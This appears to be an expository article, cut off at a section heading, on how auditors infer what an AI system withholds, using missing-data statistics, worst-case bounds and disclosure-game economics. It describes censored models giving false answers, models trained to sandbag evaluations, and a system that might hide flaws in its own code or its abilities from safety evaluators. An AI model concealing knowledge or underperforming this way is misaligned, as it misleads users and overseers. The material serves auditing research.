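# Inferring what an AI system withholds from its observed behaviour

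## What it means for an AI system to withhold an answer

An AI system can hold information that it does not give to people who ask for it. Researchers try to infer the missing answer from the system's answers to other questions, its choices, its responses to altered prompts and, where they have access, the numbers inside it. The work draws on statistics and philosophy. Statisticians have long studied surveys in which some people leave questions blank, and philosophers have long asked when behaviour justifies saying that something has a belief. Most of the AI systems studied are language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT.

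Qwen3, a family of language models from the Chinese company Alibaba, is a clear example of a system that withholds answers. In *Censored LLMs as a Natural Testbed for Secret Knowledge Elicitation*, Casademunt, Cywiński and colleagues (2026) asked two Qwen3 models about subjects that Chinese developers train their models to censor, including the 1989 Tiananmen Square protests and the treatment of Uyghurs in Xinjiang. The models usually answered questions about the Uyghurs with falsehoods, such as that the government had always protected Uyghur cultural traditions, but occasionally they answered truthfully. A model without the facts could hardly produce them by accident, so the usual answers conceal something the model knows. The study doesn't measure how often Qwen3 misleads people in general, because the researchers picked the 100 questions with the least accurate answers out of 960.

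Given a passage of text, a language model computes a probability for every possible next word or word fragment. To write an answer, it picks a likely one, adds it to the passage and repeats the process. Developers build such a model in two stages, pre-training and fine-tuning, which *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs* (Herrmann and Levinstein, 2024) describes. In pre-training, the model predicts how passages from a vast collection of text continue, and the training procedure slightly adjusts its internal settings after each prediction. Fine-tuning is further training on narrower material, often people's ratings of the model's answers, and it affects which subjects the model avoids. Qwen3 presumably acquired the facts in the first stage and most of the avoidance in the second. The model processes text through a series of layers, representing it as long lists of numbers called activations.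 Researchers with black-box access see only the input and output text, while those with white-box access can also read or change the activations or settings.

### Five cases that look alike from outside

Suppose a model's account of Tiananmen Square doesn't mention the 1989 protests. The model may lack the information because its training text never covered them. The request may have been about the square's architecture, so the protests never came up. The model may have refused to discuss the protests, or left them out of an otherwise full history. Or it may have given a false answer, for instance that nothing of note took place that year.

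Refusals are the easiest of these to count, though they have different origins. *What Large Language Models Do Not Talk About* (Noels, Bied and colleagues, 2025) analysed 156,486 descriptions of political figures by 14 models in the six official languages of the United Nations, and classed 3.3% as refusals. Some were error messages and others were stock phrases. The researchers attribute both to moderation rules, often in filters separate from the model, and a refusal from such a filter reveals little about the model itself.

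Finding omissions requires a standard for what a full answer would contain, and no such standard exists for a politician's life. Noels and colleagues therefore compared models with one another. When most models mentioned a fact, such as an accusation of war crimes, and one did not, they counted an omission. This rule misses any fact that every model leaves out. It also counts an omission when a model never learned the fact, and the researchers concede that intent is often impossible to assess. They excluded the 8.8% of descriptions that did not match a reference text, reasoning that a provider would be unlikely to steer its model into making things up. The Qwen3 answers cast doubt on that reasoning, because some of the censorship in them takes the form of false statements.

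A system that lacks information can also make a false statement instead of admitting that it doesn't know. *DeclineCraft* (2026), which tests systems that consult documents before they answer, scores admissions of missing knowledge separately from unsupported denials that something exists. If a product is newer than a system's documents, the system has no basis for denying that the product exists.

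### Telling ignorance from withholding

The wording of a refusal reveals little about its cause. Researchers use the word abstention for any response that stops short of a direct answer. In *Abstention Direction in Large Language Models*, Itai, Hirako and Yamagiwa (2026) built matched questions for three causes of abstention. A model should abstain when asked for the release date of the film *Casino Royale*, because more than one film has that title; when asked who wrote the novel *Starlight Reverie*, because the novel is invented; and when asked for a tutorial on picking a front-door lock, because the answer could do harm. In *A Unified Mechanistic Analysis of Knowledge- and Safety-Based Refusals*, Son, Kim and colleagues (2026) also kept the topic fixed. A model can't know an invented person's phone number, and a privacy rule stops it from giving out a real private person's number, but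 its replies to the two requests look much the same.

Inside the models, refusals from ignorance and refusals from policy are similar but not identical. Each shifts the activations in a characteristic direction, and across six models Son and colleagues measured a peak cosine similarity of 0.70 to 0.79 between the two directions (1 would mean identical, 0 unrelated). They also trained probes, which are small classifiers that read activations. Probes trained to detect policy refusals also detected ignorance refusals with 80 to 86% accuracy, but probes trained on ignorance refusals detected policy refusals with only 58 to 63% accuracy, where guessing gives 50%. The features that distinguish the two kinds of refusal appear mainly in the later layers. Itai and colleagues also found a component shared by both kinds. However, all of these models are small, and Son and colleagues kept only prompts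 on which all six models behaved as intended, so the separation may be less clean on everyday questions.

A system's readiness to answer is also a poor guide to what it knows. *AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) tested models from 2024 and early 2025 on more than 35,000 questions that call for abstention, such as questions with a false premise or a missing detail. Fine-tuning for step-by-step reasoning reduced abstention by 24% on average, and some models gave a definite answer right after expressing doubt in their reasoning.

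*Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) examines that gap more closely. Five reasoning models were given mathematical problems that lacked necessary information, and they abstained on between 17% and 54% of them. In many of the cases where a model had failed to abstain, interrupting its reasoning and demanding an immediate answer produced a correct "I don't know". The model in these cases withholds its recognition that the problem has no answer. One of the paper's checks for this recognition is weak, because asking a model to explain why a problem is unanswerable tells it that the problem is unanswerable. Probes of the models' internal activations avoid that flaw, and for most models they distinguished solvable from unsolvable problems with over 80% accuracy by the end of the reasoning.

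A model can also say "I don't know" when it could have found the answer. *Honesty over Accuracy* (2025) describes models whose training penalised wrong answers. In a sample of 44 abstentions, nothing in the text distinguished those that avoided an error from those on problems that models with a lighter penalty often solved.

An occasional correct answer is evidence that a model is withholding a fact, and the evidence is stronger when the answer is hard to guess. Two correct answers in ten tries at a yes-or-no question show very little, but a model that even once names the Goddess of Democracy, a statue that protesters put up in Tiananmen Square, has almost certainly learned about it. Use of the fact in a different task is also evidence. Casademunt and colleagues gave the Qwen3 models their own answers as if another model had written them, and asked whether the answers were factually correct.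 The models sorted true from false nearly as well as GPT-4.1 mini, an uncensored model. If the false answers share an official style, the models might have identified some of them by tone alone, so this evidence is more convincing when the models also give occasional correct answers.

### A notation for missing answers

Statisticians describe the problem with three variables. In a survey that asks households for their income, Y is a household's income, R is 1 if the household reports it and 0 if it does not, and Z is something the interviewer records for every household, such as the size of the home. The researcher sees both Y and Z for households with R = 1, and can learn from them how the two are related, but sees only Z for households with R = 0.

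For an AI system, Y is the honest answer, meaning the one it would give if it reported its own best guess. Suppose the question is whether soldiers killed civilians in Beijing in June 1989. If the system's best guess is yes and it declines to comment, then Y = yes and R = 0. Z could be the system's verdict on the same claim when it appears in an essay that someone wants fact-checked.

A refusal shows that R = 0. A false denial hides R as well as Y, and this makes a large practical difference. If 20 households in 100 leave the income question blank, the researcher has 80 sound figures and a gap of known size. If those 20 write down a false figure, the researcher has 100 figures, 20 of them wrong, and no mark to show which. Worse, the false figures enter the very data from which the researcher learns how Y relates to Z. The five cases look like this in the notation:

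| Case | What the observer sees | Honest answer Y | R |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does not know | An admission of ignorance | "I don't know" | 1 |
| Nobody asked | Nothing | Whatever the system would say | No value yet |
| Refuses | A refusal | The answer behind the refusal | 0, and visibly so |
| Omits | An answer with a gap | The fact left out | 0, visible only to someone who knows what to look for |
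| States something false | An ordinary answer | A different answer | 0, but looks like 1 |

A false "I don't know" belongs in the last row, which is why ignorance and withholding are so easy to confuse.

Y is the honest answer, the one the model believes, but it may not be truthful, because the belief may be false. For example, a model that repeats an error it learned from its training text is honest but not truthful. The "honesty score" of Casademunt and colleagues is a rating of factual accuracy and completeness, so it measures truthfulness. Inferring dishonesty from a low score also requires the separate evidence that Qwen3 has the facts.

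### Facts, abilities and aims

Besides facts about the world, which an outsider can often check, a system may withhold its own abilities. For example, researchers have trained models to underperform deliberately on evaluations. One clear success at a task too hard to pass by luck proves that a system has an ability, but repeated failure, however frequent, doesn't prove that it lacks one.

Aims and preferences are harder, because there may be no settled answer to withhold. *LLMs Contain Multitudes* (2026) reports that when Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct, a model from Meta, chose between pairs of countries while writing a news article, a Reddit post or a school essay, the kind of text shifted its preferences far more than rewording the question did. In *Temporal Preference Concepts and their Functions in a Large Language Model* (2026), which covers choices between short-term and long-term options by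 30 models, the framing of the scenario moved some models by more than 20 percentage points and barely moved others. The answer may therefore be undefined until someone specifies the setting. This instability doesn't show that a model has no preferences, since people also write differently for a newspaper.

### When a model can be said to believe something

The philosopher Daniel Dennett proposed the intentional stance as a practical test for belief. In the version that *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (2025) adopts, a system has a belief to the extent that one can predict its behaviour by treating it as an agent with that belief. On this view, a withheld belief is whatever belief best accounts for the rest of the system's behaviour, whether or not it is stored as a sentence in the machine. According to the paper, the test is harder to apply to language models than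 to people or animals, because a change of context easily changes what a model seems to believe, and a model may treat the description of a situation as an instruction to play a part.

*Asymmetric Communication* (2026) objects that attributing mental states to a system is a harmless shortcut with thermostats but causes real confusion with language models, whose fluent output leads people to keep making the attribution long after it has stopped being merely convenient. The objection is fair against its main target, claims that chatbots have feelings. It has less force when someone attributes a belief only to make predictions, and then tests it.

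Smolin and Wilder (2026), in *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, ran such a test by giving models 16 differently worded prompts about each of 500 cases in three domains: screening for kidney disease, the party game Werewolf, and forecasts of social science experiments. From some of the responses they inferred the model's degree of belief, a single number between 0 and 1, and used it to predict the other responses. For highly capable models, the predictions put cases in the right order 80 to 95% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Predictions for weaker models were much less accurate. The belief could also change as the model reasoned, so it sometimes belongs to one run of a model rather than to the model in general. Every unknown in the study had two possible values, and none of the tasks gave the model an obvious reason to hide its view.

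Herrmann and Levinstein had doubted in 2024 that behaviour alone could reveal stable beliefs. One can pay people for accurate forecasts, but a model has no use for the money. They proposed to look inside the model for a representation of truth, and made four demands of it:

- **Accuracy**: it should mostly be right on settled questions where one expects the model to know the answer.
- **Coherence**: it should respect logic and survive rewording. Some early probes failed here, dropping from over 80% accuracy to between 40 and 60% once the test included sentences with "not".
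- **Uniformity**: the same method of reading it should work for cities, numbers and any other subject.
- **Use**: the model should rely on it to produce its output, so that altering it alters the answers.

The more fully a representation meets these demands, the more useful it is to call it a belief. Sceptics reply that a language model only predicts the next word. Herrmann and Levinstein argue that this confuses a system's goal with its means. Evolution selected humans for reproduction, but humans still track the truth in some domains because it helps them reproduce. Smolin and Wilder's results suggest that behaviour reveals more about a model's beliefs than Herrmann and Levinstein expected, at least for strong models and yes-or-no questions.

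### Inaccessible information

Anyone can check a model's answer about Tiananmen Square against the historical record, but much of what a model represents has no such record outside it. The alignment researcher Paul Christiano calls this inaccessible information, which *Introduction to inaccessible information* describes as roughly any information a model has that an outsider cannot reliably learn. For example, a model that predicts what Alice will say next may represent her thoughts. People can check the prediction against her words, but they cannot check a description of what she was thinking.

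Training a model to explain itself may not reveal its real reasons. Suppose a model predicts that Bob will refuse ice cream today, and its real reason is that he refuses it every third day. It may sound more convincing to say that Bob avoids ice cream in cold weather and that today is cold. If the people who rate explanations cannot tell the true one from the convincing one, training may teach the model to give whatever explanation persuades them. The real reason then stays hidden even though nobody meant to censor it. An outsider can at least recognise a censored fact when it appears, but may not recognise the real reason behind a prediction.

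## How much the answers given can say about those withheld

Suppose an auditor asks a language model whether each of 1,000 short computer programs has a security flaw. The model answers yes for 100 programs and no for 500, and refuses to answer for the other 400 (R = 0). The auditor wants to know how often the model's honest answer, Y, is yes across all 1,000 programs, whether or not that answer is correct.

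The quickest estimate ignores the refusals and divides the 100 yeses by the 600 answers, which gives 16.7%. That figure holds for all 1,000 questions only if the model would have said yes to the same proportion of the questions it refused, and this depends on why it refused them. In the lecture *Missing Data*, Poole and Mackworth (2023) give the example of a useless drug that makes sick people sicker. The sickest patients drop out of the trial, so anyone who counts only the remaining patients finds fewer sick people among those who took the drug and concludes that it works.

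### Three kinds of gap

The usual way of classifying missing data goes back to work the statistician Donald Rubin published in 1976. It sorts gaps by what the chance of a missing answer depends on.

If that chance is the same for every question, the answers are missing completely at random. This would happen if a faulty connection dropped 400 of the 1,000 replies, regardless of the question or the reply. The remaining 600 would be a random sample of the 1,000, so the auditor could use the 16.7% without adjustment.

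Answers are missing at random when the chance of a refusal depends only on things the auditor can see, such as the subject of the question. Despite the name, these gaps can follow a strict pattern. Suppose 400 of the programs handle passwords, and the model answers only 100 of the questions about them, 50 with yes. It answers 500 of the 600 questions about other programs, also with 50 yeses. If only the subject affects refusal, then half of the honest answers about password programs are yes, and a tenth of those about the others. That makes 200 + 60 = 260 yeses, or 26%, compared with 16.7% (100 of 600) when counting only the answers given.

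Poole and Mackworth state the rule behind this calculation. Writing X for the visible feature, here the subject:

P(Y, X) = P(Y | X, R = 1) × P(X)

The auditor learns from the reported answers how often each subject gets a yes, and from the full list of questions how common each subject is. The rule works only if the model has answered some questions on every subject. If the model had refused all 400 password questions, the auditor could only have guessed the answers from what it said about other programs.

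Answers are missing not at random when the chance of refusal depends on the honest answer, even among questions that look alike to the auditor. For example, when asked whether a software company did something embarrassing, a model trained never to embarrass that company might answer if the truth is no and refuse if it is yes. A system that benefits from hiding certain answers would produce the same kind of pattern.

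The moderation filters around many chatbots can produce either pattern. A filter may block a reply because of the subject of the user's question, which the auditor also sees, or because of the contents of the model's draft, which the auditor never sees. The user may get the same stock phrase in both cases.

### Two data sets that look the same

The auditor can check whether refusals depend on the subject. In the password example, the model refused 75% of the questions on one subject and 17% on the other, so the answers are not missing completely at random. The auditor cannot check whether refusals depend on the honest answer, because that would require the missing answers. The two data sets below show the difficulty.

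| | Data set A | Data set B |
|---|---|---|
| Reported yes | 100 | 100 |
| Reported no | 500 | 500 |
| Refused, honest answer yes | 67 | 200 |
| Refused, honest answer no | 333 | 200 |
| Share of yes in all 1,000 | 16.7% | 30% |
| Refusal rate when the answer is yes | 40% | 67% |
| Refusal rate when the answer is no | 40% | 29% |

In data set A, refusal is unrelated to the answer. In data set B, the model refuses more than twice as often when its answer is yes as when it is no. The auditor sees 100 yeses, 500 noes and 400 refusals in both cases. Any statistical test uses only what the auditor sees, so it must give the same result on A and B. Asking a million questions would not help, because it would only estimate the shares of 10%, 50% and 40% more precisely. Sorting the questions by subject would not help either, because one can build a pair like A and B within each subject.

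In such a case, statisticians say that the share of yes answers is not identified. Miao and Tchetgen Tchetgen (2015) explain in *On Varieties of Doubly Robust Estimators Under Missingness Not at Random* that when data are missing at random, the observed data still determine how all the variables are distributed, including the partly missing one, but that when data are missing not at random, this requires further restrictions on how the gaps arise.

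Software that fills gaps automatically can hide the problem. Expectation maximization, a standard method, estimates the missing values, refits a statistical model to the completed data, and repeats until the results settle. Poole and Mackworth point out that in the drug trial the results could settle with all the dropouts counted as very sick, or with none. They warn that the method "makes up fiction about those with missing data". In the auditor's case it could return 16.7% or 30%, depending on where it started, and the output would not show that either figure was arbitrary.

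### Worst-case bounds

The economist Charles Manski developed a way to find out what incomplete data establish with no assumption at all about the gaps. It begins by splitting the total into a part the auditor knows and a part the auditor doesn't:

P(yes) = P(yes | answered) × P(answered) + P(yes | refused) × P(refused)

The first product is 1/6 × 0.6 = 0.10. In the second, the refusal rate is 0.4 and the share of yes among the refused questions is unknown. Call it q:

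P(yes) = 0.10 + 0.4q

The share q lies between 0 and 1. The total is 10% if the honest answer is yes to none of the 400 refused questions, and 50% if it is yes to all of them. Every value in between is also possible, so narrowing the range requires an assumption or more evidence.

The range is 40 percentage points wide, which equals the refusal rate. If the 1,000 programs are a random sample from a larger collection, sampling error adds about two points at the bottom and three at the top. Asking more questions would reduce the sampling error but not the 40-point width.

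Even bounds this wide support some conclusions, for example that the model doesn't consider most of the 1,000 programs flawed. If it had refused only 20 questions, the bounds would be two percentage points apart, and why it refused would hardly matter. But the bounds only limit how many of the withheld answers are yes, not which ones, so the answer to any single refused question could still be yes or no.

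They also depend on the 600 reported answers being honest. If up to 50 of the 500 noes conceal a yes, the upper bound rises to 55%. If the auditor has no grounds for such a limit, all 500 noes could be false and the upper bound is 100%. The method works here because a share must lie between 0 and 100%. If the auditor had asked how much money each flaw could cost its victims, even one missing answer could leave the average with no upper bound.

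### Trying out different assumptions

The 16.7% figure depends on an assumption nobody can test. The range from 10% to 50% needs no such assumption but may be too wide to be useful. Sensitivity analysis offers a compromise by calculating the result under several assumptions about the refused questions.

A convenient way to express these assumptions is in odds, the number of yeses for each no. Among the reported answers the odds are 100 to 500, or 0.2. Let k be the number by which one multiplies these odds to get the odds among the refused questions. Miao and Tchetgen Tchetgen give a general formula that reweights the reported answers in this way. For yes/no questions it reduces to:

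P(yes | refused) = kp / (kp + 1 − p)

where p is the share of yes among the reported answers, here 1/6. With k = 5 the formula gives one half, so 200 of the 400 refused questions have yes as their honest answer. Together with the 100 reported yeses, that makes 300, or 30%.

| k | Odds of yes among the refused | Yes in all 1,000 | Refusal rate when the answer is yes | Refusal rate when the answer is no |
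|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.2 | 16.7% | 40% | 40% |
| 5 | 1 | 30% | 67% | 29% |
| 15 | 3 | 40% | 75% | 17% |

The total approaches 10% as k falls towards 0 and 50% as k grows without limit. These limits are Manski's bounds.

Few people have an intuition about the odds of yes among refused questions, so the last two columns restate the same assumption as refusal rates, which are easier to dispute. A value of 15 means that the model refuses three quarters of the questions where its answer would be yes but only a sixth of those where it would be no. Someone who knows how the developers trained the model can judge whether that is plausible.

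The auditor can also start from a conclusion and work out what k must be for it to hold. Suppose a contract depends on whether the model considers fewer than a quarter of the programs flawed. The total reaches 25% when k is 3, so the conclusion that it is under a quarter stands only if the auditor can argue that k is less than 3. This is often more useful than a single estimate because it shows what the two sides have to argue about.

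An auditor can mistake the effect of a question's subject on refusals for an effect of its honest answer. In the password example, 160 of the 400 refused questions had yes as their honest answer. The odds of yes among them were therefore 0.67 and k was about 3.3, even though the answer did not affect any refusal. The auditor should adjust for subject first and then apply k within each subject, as the general formula of Miao and Tchetgen Tchetgen allows.

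The reported answers can't help the auditor choose k, because every value of k fits them equally well. Miao and Tchetgen Tchetgen mention one outside source, information on why the answers are missing. The auditor could also obtain honest answers to some of the refused questions by other means. Even 50 honest answers to randomly chosen refused questions would give a direct but rough estimate of k.

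### Selection models

Another approach tries to estimate from the data how an answer's content is related to whether it is withheld. The economist James Heckman developed it in the 1970s for problems such as studying wages, which researchers see only for people who have a job. People who could earn little may decide not to work, so recorded wages are higher on average than what the whole population could earn.

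A Heckman-type selection model has two equations, one for the answer and one for whether the system reports it. Each equation has a part that visible features explain and an unexplained remainder. The model allows the two remainders to be correlated and usually assumes that both are normally distributed. For the auditor, a negative correlation would mean that when the system is more inclined to call a program flawed than the visible features predict, it also tends to be less likely to report its answer than they predict.

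Without visible features, this approach fails because it has three unknowns and the data supply only two independent numbers. The unknowns are how inclined the model is to say yes, how inclined it is to answer, and the correlation between the two. Only two of the shares (10%, 50% and 40%) are independent because they must add up to 100%. A range of correlations therefore fits the data perfectly, and each gives a different estimate of the withheld answers.

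Adding features such as the subject gives the software more numbers to work with, and it will then usually produce an estimate. But the estimate's precision can come almost entirely from the assumed bell shape, for which the auditor may have no evidence. Miao and Tchetgen Tchetgen similarly point out that, in a broad class of models that includes the normal ones, even an exact formula for how the gaps arise doesn't guarantee identification.

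An excluded variable is a better source of precision. This is something that affects whether the system answers but has no effect on its honest answer. Suppose the auditor had put half of the questions, chosen at random, under a strict instruction to answer only when comfortable, and the other half under a relaxed one. The results might have been these:

| | Strict instruction | Relaxed instruction |
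|---|---|---|
| Questions | 500 | 500 |
| Reported yes | 10 | 90 |
| Reported no | 190 | 310 |
| Refused | 300 | 100 |
| Worst-case bounds on the share of yes | 2% to 62% | 18% to 38% |

The totals are the same as before. Because the questions were split into halves at random, the honest answers should have about the same share of yes in both. That share must then lie between 18% and 38%, a range half as wide as the original. The auditor found this range without assuming a bell curve.

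Reaching a single number requires another assumption. The relaxed instruction produced 200 more answers. If it added these without discouraging any others, 80 of them, or 40%, were yes. Only 5% of the answers under the strict instruction were yes, so the model seems to answer yes more often to questions it is more reluctant to answer. If the last 100 refused questions resemble the 200 extra ones, the overall share of yes is 26%. If the share of yes keeps rising and reaches 75% among those 100, the overall share is 33%. In a selection model, the shape that the user assumes determines how this trend continues.

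The instruction would fail as an excluded variable if it also changed the model's honest answers. A shadow variable, by contrast, is related to the honest answer but, once that answer is fixed, unrelated to whether the system reports it.

### How researchers treat silence from language models

Researchers who give questionnaires to language models very often find answers missing. They usually leave these gaps out, and whether that is reasonable depends on how many answers are missing and why.

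The most convincing reason to ignore missing answers is a known mechanical cause. In *Delving Into the Psychology of Machines*, Vogelsmeier, Oliveira and colleagues (2025) asked five models to invent 1,000 students each and answer a 44-question survey of study habits for every one. They requested ten students at a time, and replies often broke off partway through. For GPT-4o, the number of missing answers rose from none on the first question to 137 on the last, out of 984 usable records. The researchers judged the answers to be missing completely at random and used only complete records in their main statistical analyses.

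This judgement is reasonable for four of the five models, because limits on reply length have no obvious connection with what an invented student thinks about exams. Averaging every available answer would still give too much weight to the early questions, but using only complete records avoids that. The case is much weaker for Llama 3.1-8B, a small model from Meta. The researchers counted 35% of its data as missing and found no cause for the gaps. They relied on seeing no pattern in the gaps, but gaps that depend on the answer can also lack a visible pattern.

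A small number of gaps is another good reason. *GYROval* (Didenko, Shabanova and colleagues, 2026) gave 20 models everyday dilemmas to measure their cultural values, such as how religious or secular their choices are. Of 148,500 responses in English, 1.79% were unusable, and only 51 of those were explicit refusals. The researchers excluded the unusable responses, then repeated the analysis with each gap filled by the most common answer to the same item. Their main measure, which rates from 0 to 1 how stable the ranking of the models is when the role or topic changes, shifted by at most 0.0051.

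That supports the conclusion about the ranking as a whole, but the check is less demanding than it looks. It assumes that the missing answers resemble the reported ones, which is the point in doubt. It also filled only 1,518 of the 2,658 gaps. The remaining 1,140 match the 38 cases in which a model gave no usable answer to a dilemma in any of 30 attempts, so there was no common answer to copy. All 38 cases belong to four models. Alice AI LLM, YandexGPT and YandexGPT-Lite each lost 11 of the 225 items, so the worst-case bounds on their overall scores are almost five percentage points wide. That could matter when comparing any of them with a model ranked close to them.

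Missing responses are harder to dismiss when their frequency varies with the experimental condition. In *Replicating Human Motivated Reasoning Studies with LLMs*, Pate, He and colleagues (2026) used ten models to repeat four studies of how people reason towards conclusions they already favour. In the study about oil drilling and immigration, six models were especially likely to give no response in the control condition, which supplied no arguments. In the study about an energy law, Claude 3 Haiku failed to respond only when the prompt encouraged loyalty to a political party, while Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude 4.5 Haiku failed mostly when the prompt gave no such cue. These answers can't be missing completely at random. They could still be missing at random, since the researchers know which condition each response belongs to, but the responses can't confirm this.

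Pate and colleagues dropped a model from an analysis if more than 10% of its responses were missing in any condition, and only three of the ten models passed in all four studies. The rule prevents comparisons between a complete condition and one missing many responses, but it also means the findings mostly describe models that are willing to give opinions on politics. Even a model that passes can leave some uncertainty. If a tenth of its responses on a scale from 1 to 7 are missing, the true average could lie anywhere within a range of 0.6 points. Some of the gaps may not be refusals. The researchers gave reasoning models a longer output allowance after many failed to respond in early tests, and some replies may still have run out of room. Recording the cause of each gap would show how many did.

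Leaving out unanswered questions is least defensible when the models being compared differ greatly in how often they answer. Wilcox, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Arctic Questions, Missing Answers*, gave eight recent models 194 multiple-choice questions about Arctic science, each with an option to abstain. When the correct answer was among the options, the abstention rate ranged from 0.0% for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Terra to 63.0% for its Astra model. Some abstentions may occur because the model doesn't know the answer, but even then the researchers don't see which option it would have picked if it had to choose.

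Wilcox and colleagues advise reading a model's accuracy on the questions it answers together with its abstention rate. Their figures imply that, when a correct option was available, Astra chose it about 34% of the time and a wrong one about 3% of the time, so it was right on roughly 92% of the questions it answered. Terra answered every question and was right about 52% of the time. If Astra had been obliged to answer every question, it could have scored anywhere from 34% to 97%, so the test doesn't establish which model knows more about the Arctic. It isn't justified to score Astra at 92% by ignoring its abstentions or at 34% by counting them as errors.

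A second part of the experiment casts doubt on the higher figure. Wilcox and colleagues replaced the correct option with another wrong one and left the question unchanged. Abstention rose by 5.05 percentage points on average, although the increase was statistically significant for only two models, Astra (11.1 points) and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 (10.8 points). No experts reviewed the questions, so some of the options marked as correct may be wrong, which would make the effect look smaller than it is. For Astra and Claude Fable 5.1, abstention seems to depend partly on whether they find an acceptable answer among the options. If so, Astra would probably have scored below 92% on the questions it skipped.

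## When the system has a stake in staying silent

Suppose that the model in the running example wrote the 1,000 programs itself and benefits when reviewers approve them. A yes to the auditor's question now counts against the model, so it has a reason to answer no. This makes the 100 yeses more credible and the 500 noes less credible. The auditor also has grounds to suspect that many of the 400 refusals conceal a yes.

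Economists analyse such situations as disclosure games, in which a sender who knows something decides what to tell a receiver, who then acts on it. The difficulty comes from their conflicting interests. Jiang (2025) notes in *Module 4*, lecture slides on company managers and investors, that a manager who shared the investors' aims would always disclose the whole truth. Economists developed these games for salesmen and managers, so the results apply to an AI system only as far as their assumptions do.

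### How silence can give the answer away

In 1981 the economists Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom independently showed that, under certain conditions, a sender who is free to stay silent will disclose almost everything. Jiang illustrates this with a manager who is selling a company and wants the highest price. The company's value is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1, and the manager knows it. The manager may say nothing but can't lie, because buyers can check any figure the manager gives.

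Buyers who hear nothing might at first offer 1/2, the average value. Every manager whose company is worth more than that then does better by disclosing. The silent companies must therefore be worth between 0 and 1/2, so buyers cut their offer to 1/4. Managers with companies worth between 1/4 and 1/2 now disclose too, and the offer falls to 1/8. This process, which economists call unravelling, continues until buyers offer nothing for a silent company and only the manager of a worthless company has no reason to disclose.

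A short calculation gives the same answer. If managers stay silent when their company is worth less than some threshold T, the silent companies are worth T/2 on average, and buyers offer that much. A manager whose company is worth exactly T must do equally well by speaking and by staying silent, so T = T/2, which is true only when T is 0.

Milgrom's *Good News and Bad News* (1981) also allows for vague statements. A salesman may say that a product "meets or exceeds" a standard, and the buyer may infer that it doesn't exceed the standard by much. In equilibrium, where neither side could do better by changing only its own strategy, the buyer assumes the worst that the statement allows, so the salesman's best response is to reveal everything relevant.

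If this argument applied fully to the auditor's case, the model would answer every question where its honest answer was no. All 400 refusals would conceal a yes, and yes would be the honest answer to 50% of the questions, the upper end of the worst-case bounds.

### When the sender may know nothing

A manager can also be silent for lack of information, as the accounting researcher Ronald Dye proposed in *Disclosure of Nonproprietary Information* (1985). Managers who lack information cannot prove that they lack it, so those with bad news can pass as uninformed by staying silent. Smith's *Disclosure and Financial Markets Lecture 8* gives the equation that determines who stays silent.

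Let q be the probability that the sender is informed, and let the value again be equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1. An uninformed sender is always silent. This happens with probability 1 − q, and the average value in these cases is 1/2. An informed sender is silent when the value is below T. This happens with probability qT, and the average value is T/2. Combining the two gives:

average value given silence = [(1 − q) × 1/2 + qT × T/2] / [(1 − q) + qT]

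An informed sender exactly at the threshold does equally well either way, so T must equal this average. Multiplying out gives qT² + 2(1 − q)T − (1 − q) = 0, and the positive solution is:

T = √(1 − q) / (1 + √(1 − q))

When q is 0.5, the square root is 0.707 and T is 0.707/1.707, or about 0.41. When q is 0.9, T is 0.316/1.316, or about 0.24. The same equation shows how often senders stay silent and how many of the silent ones are hiding something:

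| Probability that the sender is informed | Informed sender is silent below | Share of all senders who are silent | Share of silent senders who are informed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.41 | 71% | 29% |
| 0.9 | 0.24 | 32% | 68% |
| 0.99 | 0.09 | 10% | 90% |

As q rises, silence becomes rarer and stronger evidence of bad news. The threshold is also a lower bound on the average value of the silent cases. Smith notes that no other disclosure policy would give silence a lower average value than the equilibrium one. So a receiver who is sure that q is 0.5 can conclude that the silent cases average at least 0.41, even if unsure that the sender is playing this game well.

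Disclosure can also be costly, for example when the sender must pay to have a claim verified. Some senders then stay silent even when everyone knows they are informed. With a cost c, Smith's condition becomes T − c = T/2, so T = 2c. If the cost is 0.1, every sender with a value below 0.2 stays silent.

### Do the assumptions hold for an AI system?

Unravelling requires that the receiver can check what the sender discloses. The model can prove that a program is flawed by supplying an input that makes it fail. Proving that a program is sound is much harder, because it means ruling out every possible attack. The model in the example has a stake in the auditor believing the program is sound, which is the claim the auditor can't easily check. The model may therefore refuse to discuss a sound program only because it has no proof to offer. Milgrom's assumption is even more demanding, as he acknowledges,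 because his buyer can also verify the statement "I have reported everything I know". An auditor who sees only a language model's text can't verify that.

The receiver must also know that the sender is informed. An auditor often can't tell whether a model is refusing out of ignorance or because of a policy, so the version with uninformed senders fits the auditor's position better. But that version assumes a single known value of q, the probability that the sender is informed. For a language model, q is presumably near 1 for famous events and much lower for obscure ones. An auditor could estimate q separately for each subject from how often the model correctly answers comparable questions when it has nothing to gain from silence.

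It is often unclear which answer an AI system would want to hide, or whether it wants to hide any. A seller always wants a higher price, but the preferences that language models express can change with the kind of text they are writing. A system might benefit from seeming capable to a customer and weak to a safety evaluator. Its silence about an ability would then suggest to the customer that it lacks the ability, and to the evaluator that it has it. The system also may not know what the questioner wants to hear. *Silence is Safest* (2018), a post on Columbia Law School's corporate law blog, the CLS Blue Sky Blog, identifies uncertainty about the audience's preferences as a reason for firms not to disclose. A model with the same uncertainty might refuse to answer regardless of whether its answer was yes or no.

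Sometimes the sender's incentives favour revealing bad news. *No news is good news* considers managers who disclose bad news early because they fear lawsuits for hiding it. If investors expected this, they would take silence as a sign of good news and the share price would rise. But managers with bad news can stay silent too, so investors can't keep rewarding silence.

Finally, the sender must lose something when the receiver assumes the worst. A seller loses money immediately, but a chatbot may lose nothing when a user decides that it is hiding something, unless that judgement affects how its developers train or deploy it. Dye (2017), in *Optimal disclosure decisions when there are penalties for nondisclosure*, found that punishing silence can backfire. In his model, a seller who conceals an estimate of an asset's value may have to pay damages to the buyer. Higher damages, or a higher chance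 of being caught, make the seller disclose less often. A likely explanation is that buyers will pay more for an asset that comes with a chance of compensation. If a developer penalised a model for refusing, the questioner would receive no compensation, so the result may not carry over.

The theory isn't reliable even for the managers it describes. Smith points out that managers disclose bad news more often than these models can explain. They may want a reputation for openness or fear being sued. The auditor can therefore assume, as a worst case, that every refusal conceals a yes, but would need separate evidence to use that assumption as an estimate.

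### Refusals that serve no interest of the system

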